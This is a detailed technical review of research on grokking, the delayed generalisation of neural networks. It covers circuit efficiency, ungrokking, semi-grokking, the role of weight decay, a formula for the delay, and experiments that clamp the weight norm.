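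They repeated this with different random starting weights, strengths of weight decay and dataset sizes, then sorted the finished networks into six bands by the logit of the correct answer. As predicted, within a band, memorising networks trained on more examples had larger norms, while the norms of the general networks did not depend on the amount of data.

However, the norms varied widely between runs, much more among memorisers than among general networks, and some memorisers were more efficient than some general networks. Varma and colleagues suspect that many circuits carry out the same algorithm with different efficiency, and that the starting weights determine which one a network finds. General networks can differ in their key frequencies, for example. The premise that the general solution needs smaller weights therefore applies to typical circuits at a given dataset size.

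Random labels may also overstate how large the weights must be to memorise real sums. A network that has learned that a + b equals b + a can store one answer for two examples, but it can't do this if the two examples have independent random labels. To account for this, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, gave each pair and its swapped version the same random label when they measured how much a network can memorise.

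Newer papers compare norms at different points in the same grokking run. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the squared norm was between 7.5 and 28.5 times as large at memorisation as after grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports that the norm fell in all 14 of the examined runs that had a real delay before generalisation. The median fall was to 0.42 of the norm at memorisation, which means the squared norm fell by a factor of about 5.7.

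These ratios do not measure efficiency, because the logits were not held equal. In a run that Varma and colleagues examined closely, the norm fell between epochs 200 and 1,500 while the logits from both circuits were still rising. Weight decay was probably removing weights that neither circuit needed, and a ratio based on the norm at the moment of memorisation includes those weights in the norm attributed to memorising.

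Truong and colleagues also found the opposite pattern on sparse parity, where their networks ended with a larger norm than they had at memorisation and none of the 15 runs showed a delay. One would expect this from the theory if the general solution does not need a smaller norm. But Merrill and colleagues did get grokking on a parity task in a different set-up, so the task alone does not determine whether grokking occurs.

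### Ungrokking

The second prediction is that a network that has already grokked should return to memorisation if its training set is then cut to below the critical size. Memorising the remaining examples would take smaller weights than fitting them with the general rule, so weight decay should drive the network back to memorisation. Varma and colleagues named this ungrokking.

In one experiment, networks were trained on the whole addition table and then on only a small part of it. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 examples, with ten runs at each size. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. On the largest, the networks kept the rule. At sizes in between, some networks settled at intermediate test accuracy.

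The rule still gives the right answer to every example in the reduced training set. The only change is that there are fewer answers to memorise. Ungrokking therefore differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning from new examples.

The third prediction is that the critical dataset size and the final accuracy are the same for any positive strength of weight decay, λ. In the two-circuit model, λ affects the size of the total logit but not how it is split between the circuits. When Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a range of λ values, the curves of test accuracy against dataset size nearly coincided. If weight decay were simply a pressure to generalise, stronger decay should have preserved the rule on smaller datasets.

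They repeated the experiment on nine more tasks in modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations, training for 100,000 steps on the reduced sets. Accuracy fell on many of the tasks, often to nearly zero. For most tasks, the point at which it fell again did not depend on λ.

Kataria seems to contradict this. In a sweep of 384 configurations on addition and division, nearly all networks grokked when λ was 1 or more, and fewer than 60% did when λ was 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorisation is stable below a critical λ of about 1, however long training lasts. But the runs stopped after 150,000 steps, and Kataria's fit shows that networks take longer to grok as λ gets smaller. A network that would have grokked at step 300,000 counts as a failure. Varma and colleagues' claim is about where training ends up, which runs with a fixed limit cannot test.

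Ungrokking also suggests that κ in the two-circuit model is below 2. For κ above 2, pure reliance on the rule is a local minimum for the same reason that pure memorisation is, so a fully grokked network should keep relying on the rule even after memorising comes to need smaller weights, but it does not. When Varma and colleagues compared networks of equal norm after ungrokking, the rule's share of the logits rose smoothly with dataset size, which also fits a κ below 2. Yet if κ meant depth, it would be above 2 even for a one-layer transformer, which passes its input through several weight matrices in turn. It is therefore safer to treat κ as a free parameter of a rough model. The measured shares are rough too, because Varma and colleagues could identify the rule's contribution but had to count everything else as memorisation, a method that they say tends to overstate the rule.

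### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. Either one circuit takes over, or the network ends up with a mixture of both and gets only some of the test answers right. Varma and colleagues' theory allows both outcomes, but they looked for the second, which they called semi-grokking.

Semi-grokking was hard to find because grokking takes much longer as the training set shrinks, and the critical size varies between runs. The researchers therefore trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size, hoping that chance would make the two circuits evenly matched in a few networks. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one example finished at 83% test accuracy.

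Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then improved. One network, trained on 1,532 examples, reached about 55% test accuracy at epoch 8 million and stayed there for another 10 million epochs. Then its norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues think it had found a more efficient version of the rule, and they guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have done the same with more training. If so, semi-grokking is often a long but temporary stage before grokking, not a final balance between two circuits.

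Another difficulty is that the critical size depends on the network's starting weights. Networks trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already grokked kept 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the best available circuit of each kind, the two figures should agree. Varma and colleagues confirmed that, on the reduced datasets, networks that started out grokked reached a lower final training loss than networks that started from random weights, so training from scratch was not finding the solution with the lowest loss. They call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept", and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking below it.

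The theory also assumes that no circuit has an efficiency between that of pure memorisation and that of the full rule. Varma and colleagues do not expect this to hold for realistic tasks, and it can fail even on small ones. Gu and colleagues built a table of 64 symbols in which one binary feature of the answer follows a rule and the rest is random. Networks trained on 30% of the table got the binary feature right in more than 98% of unseen cases, but their complete answers were no better than chance. A network can evidently learn a rule for one part of an answer and memorise the rest.

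### Larger and smaller networks

The number of examples needed to generalise also depends on the size of the network. Huang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of seven widths on between 2,000 and 4,000 sums modulo 113, with 11 runs for each combination. The widest network (64) generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while the narrowest (32) needed 4,000. They also found semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 examples below these thresholds. They plot averages over runs, so some of the intermediate accuracies could come from a mixture of successful and failed runs, but they also show a single network that stopped partway.

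The theory predicts that the parameter norms the two circuits need should cross, but not that the crossing point should be lower in a wider network.

The third premise, that the general circuit is slower to learn, has independent support. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long small transformers took to generalise on modular division and, separately, how long they took to fit random labels containing the same amount of information. The smaller networks generalised sooner than they could memorise, and showed no delay even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. Larger networks memorised faster. The smallest size at which every run showed a delay was close to, but not exactly, the size at which memorising became faster than generalising.

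For grokking to occur, a network must therefore have room to memorise and must also learn to memorise faster than it learns the general solution, as in the simulation by Varma and colleagues. They leave open why the general circuit is slower to learn.

### Which results do other theories predict?

Several of these results are weaker evidence for circuit efficiency because rival theories predict them too. Neyshabur and colleagues found much of the first result in 2017, when they trained an image classifier on subsets of a standard collection of photographs. Relative to the margin, the classifier's norm was larger when the labels were random than when they were true, and the gap widened as the training set grew. The researchers were testing the older idea that networks with small norms generalise better, which involves no competition between circuits.

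The prediction that grokking needs a minimum amount of data is even more common. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a critical dataset size without mentioning norms. It treats training as movement between candidate solutions joined by paths. Removing examples removes paths, and below a certain number of examples no path leads from memorisation to the rule. Ungrokking counts against this picture because, if the paths run in both directions, removing the path to the rule should also stop a network that has reached the rule from returning to memorisation.

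*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives thresholds in another way. Early in training, a wide network behaves like a kernel method, which combines fixed features of its inputs without learning new ones. The paper proves that kernel methods of the relevant kind need to see at least a constant fraction of the table to learn addition modulo p. Later, the network starts to learn features. A two-layer network that separates the answers well while keeping its largest weight small can generalise from a fraction that shrinks roughly as 1/p^(1/3).

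They measure a network by its largest weight rather than its parameter norm because earlier theoretical work ties AdamW to the largest weight. Varma and colleagues also trained with AdamW, so their ungrokking results do not show that the parameter norm is the measure that matters. A theory in which the largest weight is smaller for the rule than for memorisation could make the same predictions.

The closest rival explanation comes from *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), which proves that grokking occurs in several simplified settings with large starting weights and weak weight decay. Training first leads to a solution that overfits, and weight decay later corrects it. This account attributes the delay to the large starting weights rather than to a general circuit that forms slowly. But if weight decay eventually selects the smallest solution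 that fits the data, this account also predicts ungrokking, because the smallest solution on a small enough dataset is a memorised one. The selected solution also hardly depends on λ when weight decay is weak.

Ungrokking and its independence of λ are Varma and colleagues' best evidence, because they predicted both in advance and several other explanations of grokking give no reason to expect either. These results support the claim that the size of the training set determines which solution weight decay favours. They give much less support to the idea of two separate circuits, each needing its own fixed parameter norm.

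## How does weight decay move a network from memorising to generalising, and how long does it take?

Comparing the norms of two circuits shows which one weight decay should favour, but it doesn't explain how a network moves from one to the other when the training loss and its gradient are already close to zero. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) explains this movement using a network with only two weights.

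### Two weights and one example

The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Musat trained it on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2, using squared-error loss. The loss is therefore (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 2. For example, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3) all fit the example perfectly. The solutions form a straight line on a graph of w₁ against w₂.

This line is a simple case of a zero-loss manifold, the set of all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. In a real network the manifold is usually curved and has many dimensions.

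Only one point on the line, (1, 1), adds every pair of numbers correctly, and it is also the point with the smallest norm. A network with weights (2, 0) doubles the first number and ignores the second, so it answers 3 + 4 with 6.

Suppose training starts at (2, 0). The loss is zero there, so only weight decay acts on the weights. They can be split into two parts, (2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1), and weight decay shrinks both. Shrinking the (1, 1) part brings the sum of the weights below 2, which raises the loss, and the loss gradient pushes the sum back up. Shrinking the (1, −1) part leaves the sum unchanged, so the loss gradient doesn't oppose it. The weights move along the line until only (1, 1) is left.

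With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², each step multiplies the difference w₁ − w₂ by 1 − ηλ, while the sum settles at 8/(4 + λ), just under 2. The table shows a run with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Test loss is the average squared error when x₁ and x₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so it equals (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)².

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Squared norm | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
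| 0 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 700 | 1.494 | 0.501 | 0.00002 | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| 2,300 | 1.098 | 0.897 | 0.00002 | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 1.004 | 0.991 | 0.00002 | 1.99 | 0.0001 |

The delay occurs because training removes 40% of any error in the sum at every step, but takes about 700 steps to halve the difference between the weights. Musat's own runs started away from the line, at (−1, 1), and came close to it near (0, 2) in about ten steps. They then took a few hundred more to generalise.

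Weight decay leads to addition here only because addition is the solution with the smallest norm. The training example would be the same if the true rule were "double the first number", since that rule also turns the inputs (1, 1) into 2. A network with weights (2, 0) would then be correct from the start, and weight decay would raise its test loss from 0 to 2 by moving the weights to (1, 1).

### The same movement in larger networks

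Musat proves that as a network approaches a zero-loss manifold, the share of the loss gradient pointing along the manifold shrinks to zero. The loss can therefore keep the network near the manifold, but it hardly moves the network along it. Weight decay moves the network along the manifold in the direction in which the norm falls fastest.

A theorem by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, covers the whole run, including the part before memorisation. It concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and describes what happens as λ approaches zero. It rests on three assumptions:

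- The loss is a smooth function of the weights.
- Without weight decay, the weights would stay bounded during training, which ensures that they settle at some point.
- Around that point, the places where the gradient is zero form a smooth manifold of local minima, and the loss curves upwards in every direction that leads off it.

Training then has a fast phase and a slow one. In the fast phase, the network follows almost the same path as it would without weight decay and arrives at the same point on the manifold. In the slow phase, which takes time proportional to 1/λ, it moves along the manifold by gradient descent on the squared norm. Weak enough weight decay therefore makes almost no difference over any fixed training time, but even very weak weight decay can determine where the network ends up if training lasts long enough.

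Boursier and colleagues illustrated the two phases with a model that fills in missing entries of a table. They built a 20 × 20 table by adding three patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. They trained the model on half the entries and let it use up to ten patterns. By time 1 (100 steps in this experiment), it fit those entries but predicted the rest poorly. From around time 100, all but three of its patterns began to fade, and by time 10,000 (a million steps), it had recovered the original table. A smaller norm favours fewer patterns in this model, so weight decay again led to the right rule. The theorem does not strictly cover the end of this run, because the manifold can stop being smooth where patterns vanish.

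The theorem does not guarantee that the network reaches the smallest norm on the manifold. The network can stop wherever no small movement along the manifold would reduce the norm further, even if a solution with a much smaller norm exists elsewhere on it. The theorem also does not imply that test loss improves. For that, Boursier and colleagues rely on the separate observation that smaller norms often go with better generalisation.

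The theorem also doesn't cover the standard grokking experiment, which uses cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, so without weight decay the weights never settle, as the second assumption requires. Musat's proofs also cover only squared error. Both papers assume plain gradient descent with very small λ, whereas Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with λ = 1. Movement along a zero-loss manifold is a plausible approximation for their network, but nobody has derived it from these theorems.

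Musat tested the idea on modular addition with squared error. In five small networks that added numbers modulo 11, the weight updates came closest to the predicted direction while the networks were grokking. There were only seven test pairs, so these runs are better evidence about the direction of the updates than about generalisation.

Musat simulated a network that added numbers modulo 37 and had 70% of the sums for training. Every step set the output weights to the smallest values that fitted the training answers exactly, and moved the first-layer weights in the direction that reduced the total norm. Training loss was therefore zero throughout and could not favour one solution over another. Test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps but reached 100% after about 2,000, and the first-layer weights formed circles like those in the rotation algorithm. Reducing the norm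 was enough to produce both the delay and the rule, at least in a simplified network whose output layer always adjusts instantly.

### A formula for the delay

If the training gradient is negligible after memorisation, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The squared norm, V, then shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ)², which is very close to e^(−2ηλ) when ηλ is small. Starting from V_mem at memorisation, it reaches V_mem·e^(−2ηλt) after t steps. If the network generalises once V has fallen to some lower value, V_post, the delay is

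delay ≈ log(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ),

where log is the natural logarithm. Doubling λ halves the delay, while the norms have a much weaker effect. With ηλ = 0.001, doubling V_mem adds only about 350 steps.

Truong and colleagues proposed this law in March 2026, but without the factor of 2. They assumed that the squared norm shrinks by a fraction ηλ at each step, but that is the rate for the weights themselves, and the squared norm shrinks twice as fast.

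Their experiments let us check which version is right. They trained one-layer transformers on half the addition table modulo 97, using AdamW with η = 0.001, and tried eight values of λ with ten random starts each. They measured the delay as the number of steps between training accuracy passing 99% and accuracy on held-out sums doing so. For four of the eight values, all ten networks grokked. The delays below follow from the averages Truong and colleagues report.

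| λ | V_mem | V_post | Measured delay | Formula with the 2 | Formula without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 12,100 | 9,700 | 19,400 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 4,200 | 3,950 | 7,900 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,150 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 1.0 | 2,648 | 266 | 990 | 1,140 | 2,280 |

The formula is within about 20% of every measured delay when it includes the factor of 2. Omitting that factor makes the predicted delays 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as the measured ones.

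The same correction changes the interpretation of another result. Truong and colleagues fitted a curve to the falling squared norm at λ = 1 and found that it approached its final level at a rate of 0.0014 per step. They compared this with ηλ = 0.001 and concluded that AdamW speeds up the shrinking by about 40%. But weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm at a rate of 0.002 per step, so the measured rate was about 30% slower, as one would expect if the training loss were still counteracting some of the decay.

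### Which part of the formula has support?

The sweep is good evidence that the delay is roughly proportional to 1/λ, but it provides much less evidence about the norms. Multiplying each measured delay by λ gives about 1,210, 1,260, 1,070 and 990, so the largest is 1.27 times the smallest. Under the full formula, dividing these numbers by log(V_mem/V_post) should bring them closer together, but it increases that ratio to 1.44. Over this range, a plain 1/λ rule fits slightly better than the full formula.

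Truong and colleagues tested the effect of the norms more directly by varying the modulus from 53 to 127 with λ fixed at 1. V_mem was 28.5 times V_post at the smallest modulus and 7.5 times at the largest. The delay fell along with this ratio, and the formula put the runs in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delays across 49 runs. But it underestimated the size of the change. The average measured delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, a factor of 3.6, while the formula predicts a fall from about 1,680 to 1,000, a factor of 1.7.

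Changing the task causes a larger error in the predicted delay. For multiplication modulo 97, the delay calculated from the norms is about 1,600 steps, but the actual delay was 3,320.

One reason for these errors, visible in the two-weight network, is that the formula treats all the weights as free to shrink, although the loss holds part of the weight vector in place. In the run that started at (2, 0), the squared norm falls from 4 towards 2, so the formula gives a delay of log(2)/0.002, or about 350 steps. At step 350, the squared norm is still close to 3 and the test loss has only halved. For plain gradient descent along a zero-loss manifold, the formula gives the shortest time in which the norm could fall that far, and the real time can be much longer.

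Measured delays can also be shorter than the formula gives, as at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. In 990 steps at λ = 1, weight decay alone would have reduced the squared norm from 2,648 to about 366, well above the listed V_post of 266. Either the networks passed 99% accuracy before their norm finished falling, or AdamW's gradient steps helped reduce it.

The formula accounts less well for the effect of the learning rate, η. Because η enters the formula in the same way as λ, making it 20 times smaller should make the delay about 20 times longer if the norms stay similar. When Truong and colleagues lowered η from 0.002 to 0.0001, the average time to grok rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of about 120. These times include memorisation, and the norms may also have changed, but the product ηλ alone does not determine the timescale.

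In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026), a two-layer transformer learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 together, with the same learning rate and optimiser.

| λ | Average step at which addition generalised | Step × λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,800 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,000 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,500 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,100 |
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,300 |

The 1/λ pattern holds well up to λ = 0.5. However, at λ = 0.1 these networks took about eight times as long as those of Truong and colleagues. For the formula to produce a delay of 98,000 steps, the squared norm would have to fall by a factor of more than 300 million. Weight decay evidently controls the speed here too, but how far the weights have to move depends on factors the total norm does not capture. The two tasks in Xu's network generalised within about 1% of each other's time on average, apart from a 1.5% gap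 at λ = 1. This suggests that they shared one slow process.

Truong and colleagues suggest using their law to predict how long a network will take to grok, based on measurements of the norm for a short while after memorisation. In 60 runs with a single setting, their predictions were off by 35% on average, and 57 of the 60 were too long. Even accurate predictions would not show that the falling norm causes the network to generalise. Experiments that hold the norm fixed can test that.

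### Too little weight decay and too much

None of the networks in the March sweep grokked at λ = 0.01 or λ = 0.001. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a gap between V_mem and V_post, but they stopped these runs after 15,000 steps, and the formula would predict no grokking that early. At λ = 0.01, the delay would be about 97,000 steps if the norm ratio were similar to the one at λ = 0.1. Weight decay could have removed only about a quarter of the squared norm before the run ended, and the measured fall was 19%. The "V_post" for these runs is the norm of a network that had not yet generalised, so it cannot show that no smaller solution was reachable.

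Networks fail to grok under strong weight decay for a different reason. At λ = 2, the squared norm was only about 600 when the networks memorised, less than a quarter of its value at λ = 1, and it was still about 600 at the end. Three of the ten networks grokked, after an average of nearly 44,000 steps. The formula gives a delay close to zero when the norm does not fall, so something else must have delayed these three. They also seem to conflict with a theorem in the same paper, which states that a delay is possible only if the norm is larger at memorisation than after grokking. The norm may have fallen in the three successful runs without this showing in the averages. At λ = 5 no network grokked, and Truong and colleagues report no norm at memorisation.

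How much weight decay is too much depends on the optimiser. Truong and colleagues repeated the λ = 1 experiment with stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale the gradient for each weight as AdamW does. In all five runs, weight decay overwhelmed the training gradient from the start and drove the weights almost to zero, so the networks never memorised anything and never reached the manifold, which they must do before they can slide along it.

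*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, July 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in much smaller networks. Ootani trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on 80 of the 100 sums modulo 10, and counted a run as successful if its accuracy on the other 20 ever reached 70%. The share of successful runs was 20% without weight decay, 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at λ = 0.1 and 0% at λ = 1. At λ = 1, the best accuracy each run reached averaged only 2%.

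The low success rate at λ = 0.01 may again be partly due to the short training time. Ootani used a learning rate of 0.003 and at most 1,500 passes through the training set, or 7,500 steps. In that time, weight decay can remove at most 36% of the squared norm at λ = 0.01, but almost 99% at λ = 0.1. The two runs in ten that succeeded without weight decay must have generalised in some other way. These networks also memorised the training set only shortly before they generalised, so the experiment measures weight decay's effect on the chance of success better than its effect on the delay.

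Ootani's other experiments show how easily chance can distort such a sweep. Changing the number of processor threads alters only the order in which a computer adds numbers, and hence the rounding errors. Ootani compared 300 pairs of runs that were identical except that one used one thread and the other used four. In 49 pairs, one run grokked and the other didn't. The totals were similar, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. Ootani estimates that a success rate based on ten runs is uncertain by 15 to 30 percentage points. The contrast between 90% and 0% is reliable despite this uncertainty, but three successes out of ten at λ = 2 in the March sweep give only a rough idea of where weight decay becomes too strong.

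## Is the norm a cause of the delay or a by-product?

To find out whether the falling norm makes a network grok, researchers have to set the norm themselves and see whether it groks at a different time.

### Starting with larger weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) first measured how well a network can do at each norm. They scaled the weights back to a chosen norm after every optimiser step and recorded the training and test loss at the end of training. In their simplest task, a small network learned from 100 examples to imitate another network. Training loss fell as the norm rose towards that of standard random starting weights and was close to zero at every larger norm, so its plot against the norm is L-shaped. The plot of test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near the standard norm. The middle range, where networks generalise best, is known as the Goldilocks zone.

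Above this zone, a network can easily fit its training examples without generalising. If it starts there, it memorises quickly but generalises only after weight decay has brought its norm down. Liu and colleagues tested this on the imitation task. Networks that started at twice the standard norm never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and generalised sooner with more. Networks that started at half the standard norm generalised quickly in all three cases.

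They then produced grokking on a task where it doesn't normally occur, recognising handwritten digits. They trained a network on 1,000 images instead of the usual 60,000 and multiplied its starting weights by a constant (9 in one set of runs). The network soon fitted the training images, but its test accuracy improved much later. These runs used squared-error loss. In the version published a year later, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023) add that the effect is milder with cross-entropy. The delay was weaker on film reviews. With starting weights six times the usual size, a network fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000.

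Reducing the norm can also nearly remove the delay. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 with smaller starting weights and kept its norm at 0.8 times the standard starting value throughout training. Training and test accuracy rose almost together.

These experiments show that the size of the weights can affect the delay. They don't isolate the effect of the norm, because larger starting weights also make a network's early outputs larger and can change what it learns first. Holding the norm at a single value also can't show how the delay varies with the norm.

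### A norm that looks like a threshold

In June 2026, Truong, Doan and colleagues fixed the norm at a series of levels in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Three of the four authors had also worked on the March delay law, so the two papers are not independent tests of the same idea. Their main network had an embedding, one hidden layer and an output layer. It learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the table, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1.

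They first let networks train freely and recorded the norm when test accuracy reached 90%. They varied the training set from 30% to 65% of the table, but this norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4, a variation of 1–2%. The learning rate hardly affected it either. At λ = 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold, while the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

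If a network groks when its norm falls to a critical value, that value must depend on the set-up. It was about 63 at λ = 0.3, 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3, and it rose with the modulus.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, from March 2026, reports a looser version of this pattern across architectures. It uses the root-mean-square norm, the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. Five models of the same width, both transformers and non-transformers, grokked at values between 0.016 and 0.025. A model with ReLU units and one with GELU units, a smoother alternative, grokked at almost the same norm, although the delay was 180,000 steps with ReLU and 26,000 with GELU. The researchers concluded that the type of unit affects how fast a network reaches the threshold but not where the threshold is.

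That comparison overstates the effect of the units, because the GELU model also had twice the weight decay. With equal weight decay its delay was 54,000 steps, so the units account for a factor of about 3.3 rather than 6.9. The study also has only one run of each model.

Neither set of measurements can establish a threshold. The norm falls anyway when training is unconstrained, and similar networks may have similar norms when they grok simply because they followed similar paths.

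### Holding the norm fixed

To test the threshold, Truong and colleagues clamped the norm. Starting at a fixed point after memorisation, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple, ρ, of its value at grokking in unclamped training. At ρ = 1.15, the norm stays 15% above the supposed threshold. They trained 16 networks at each value of ρ, and each network had the same starting weights and training data at every value.

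| ρ | Held norm | Median steps to grok | Exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 1,320 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,600 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 38,700 |

The networks grokked at every norm the clamp imposed, so the norm does not have to reach a particular critical value. But the norm strongly affected how long grokking took. The time to grok was roughly proportional to exp(7.5ρ), so it about doubled with each increase of 0.1 in ρ. The last column applies this rule starting from the measured time at ρ = 1. The same rule, with coefficients of ρ between 7.1 and 7.9, fitted the results for four moduli from 41 to 71.

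In free training, a norm of about 55 is just the value the norm has fallen to by the time the network generalises. The logarithmic law from March describes how long the norm takes to fall, so it cannot explain delays during which the norm stays constant.

Weight decay does almost nothing in the clamped runs, because it shrinks all the weights by the same fraction and the clamp immediately scales them back up. Only the training gradient is left to move the network from memorising to generalising. It can do this because cross-entropy keeps falling as the right answer's lead over the others grows. When the norm is fixed, any increase in that lead is a larger lead for the same norm, which is what Varma and colleagues mean by a more efficient circuit. The preference for efficient circuits can therefore persist without any shrinking of the weights.

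When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the norm at grokking, and then let training continue freely, the time to grok stayed within about 15% of normal. Holding the norm at a value between 0.90 and 1.15 times the norm at grokking changed the time by up to a factor of seven. A one-time increase has less effect because weight decay soon reverses it. Weight decay alone would remove a 30% excess in about 260 steps, while these networks need about 4,000 steps to grok. A ninefold excess, as in the digit experiment, would take about 2,200 steps to remove at the same rate, and much longer with weaker weight decay. This is probably why larger starting weights could cause such a long delay in *Omnigrok*.

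In a follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) tested whether the constant rescaling slows the network down regardless of the norm. He trained a network for 800 steps, then continued training from copies of it. One copy, clamped at its current norm, took another 7,200 steps to grok. A second, clamped at a norm 15% higher, took about 24,200. Both copies went through the same rescaling at every step, so the difference comes from the value of the norm.

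### Delay or prevention?

Truong and colleagues' earlier report that a high norm prevents grokking was based on runs that were too short. At ρ = 1.30, none of their networks grokked in runs of 20,000 steps. Most grokked in runs of 30,000 steps, and all did in a separate set of runs of up to 160,000 steps, the slowest before step 47,000. Similarly, a transformer clamped at ρ = 1.15 seemed stuck after 30,000 steps but grokked at around 74,000.

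Rounding errors make the evidence at the highest norms less secure than this suggests. When logits are very large, the probability of the right answer can round to exactly 1, and that example then stops contributing to the gradient. Truong found this in 31% of training examples at ρ = 1.25. Those networks grokked after about 25,000 steps, but when Truong repeated the runs with more precise arithmetic, they had not grokked by step 60,000. At ρ = 1.15, the more precise arithmetic gave nearly the same result.

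The exponential rule is therefore reliable only up to about ρ = 1.15. At ρ = 1.30, the time in the table is shorter than the rule predicts, which Truong and colleagues took as a sign that the effect levels off. The shortfall may be a rounding artefact, and the true delay may grow even faster than predicted.

At still higher norms, it hardly matters in practice whether grokking is delayed or prevented. If the rule held up to ρ = 2, the networks in the table would need over 7 million steps. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained transformers on addition modulo 97 at two to three times their usual norm. All ten ordinary networks grokked within 50,000 steps, but none of the 15 high-norm networks did, and nobody knows whether they would have grokked eventually.

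A norm can also be too low. For addition modulo 31, networks clamped at ρ = 0.85 memorised the training examples, but their test accuracy rose only slowly and they did not grok before the runs ended. Truong and colleagues suggest that a network needs some minimum norm to form the general solution efficiently.

### Why does a larger norm slow generalisation?

Large weights may cause the delay by making each update matter less. The size of an update relative to the weights it changes is the effective learning rate, and the clamp lowers it as the norm goes up. If this were the whole explanation, a higher learning rate would cancel the effect. But networks at ρ = 1.30 still took 16,893 steps with a learning rate eight times as high, about four times the 4,077 steps taken by networks at ρ = 1 with the original rate, even though their effective learning rate was about six times as high.

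Truong tested another explanation, that larger weights matter because they produce larger logits. When the logits are large, the right answer already has a probability close to 1, so the gradient of the loss is small. To separate the effect of the norm from that of the logits, Truong clamped the norm and divided the logits by a constant, τ, before computing the loss. This makes the network's predictions less confident without shrinking the weights.

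At ρ = 1.15 and modulus 59, networks took 12,600 steps to grok with τ = 1 and 3,450 with τ = 1.7, slightly fewer than the 3,675 needed at ρ = 1 with unchanged logits. The time to memorise stayed at about 175 to 200 steps. Matching the size of the logits to that at ρ = 1 removed 83% of the delay caused by the higher norm for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97. Most of the effect of the norm under cross-entropy therefore comes from the size of the logits.

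This explanation fails for squared-error loss, because the targets fix how large the outputs should be. Raising ρ from 1 to 1.15 still made grokking take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long with this loss, compared with 3.4 times under cross-entropy. Truong does not explain this remaining effect.

If the norm works mainly through the logits, it should matter less in networks where the scale of most weights doesn't affect the logits. LayerNorm makes this true of the weights before it by rescaling the network's activations to a fixed size. Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm and found that its total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% with the size of the training set. The norm of the output matrix, which turns the final activations into logits, varied by only 3–5%. Clamping the output matrix above its usual norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two, and clamping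 other groups of weights had similar effects.

Without LayerNorm, the total norm mattered again. The median time to grok was 718 steps at ρ = 0.85, 6,608 at ρ = 1 and 73,966 at ρ = 1.15. The exponent was about 15, twice that of the simpler network, so an increase of 0.1 in ρ made grokking take almost five times as long.

### Is a high norm just weak regularisation?

Truong and colleagues compared the clamped networks with networks trained freely at values of λ from 1 to 8. Low clamped norms gave the same combinations of norm and grokking time as strong weight decay, so the researchers do not count the faster grokking at low norms as a separate effect of the clamp. They do count the delay at high norms as a separate effect, because none of the freely trained networks grokked at such high norms.

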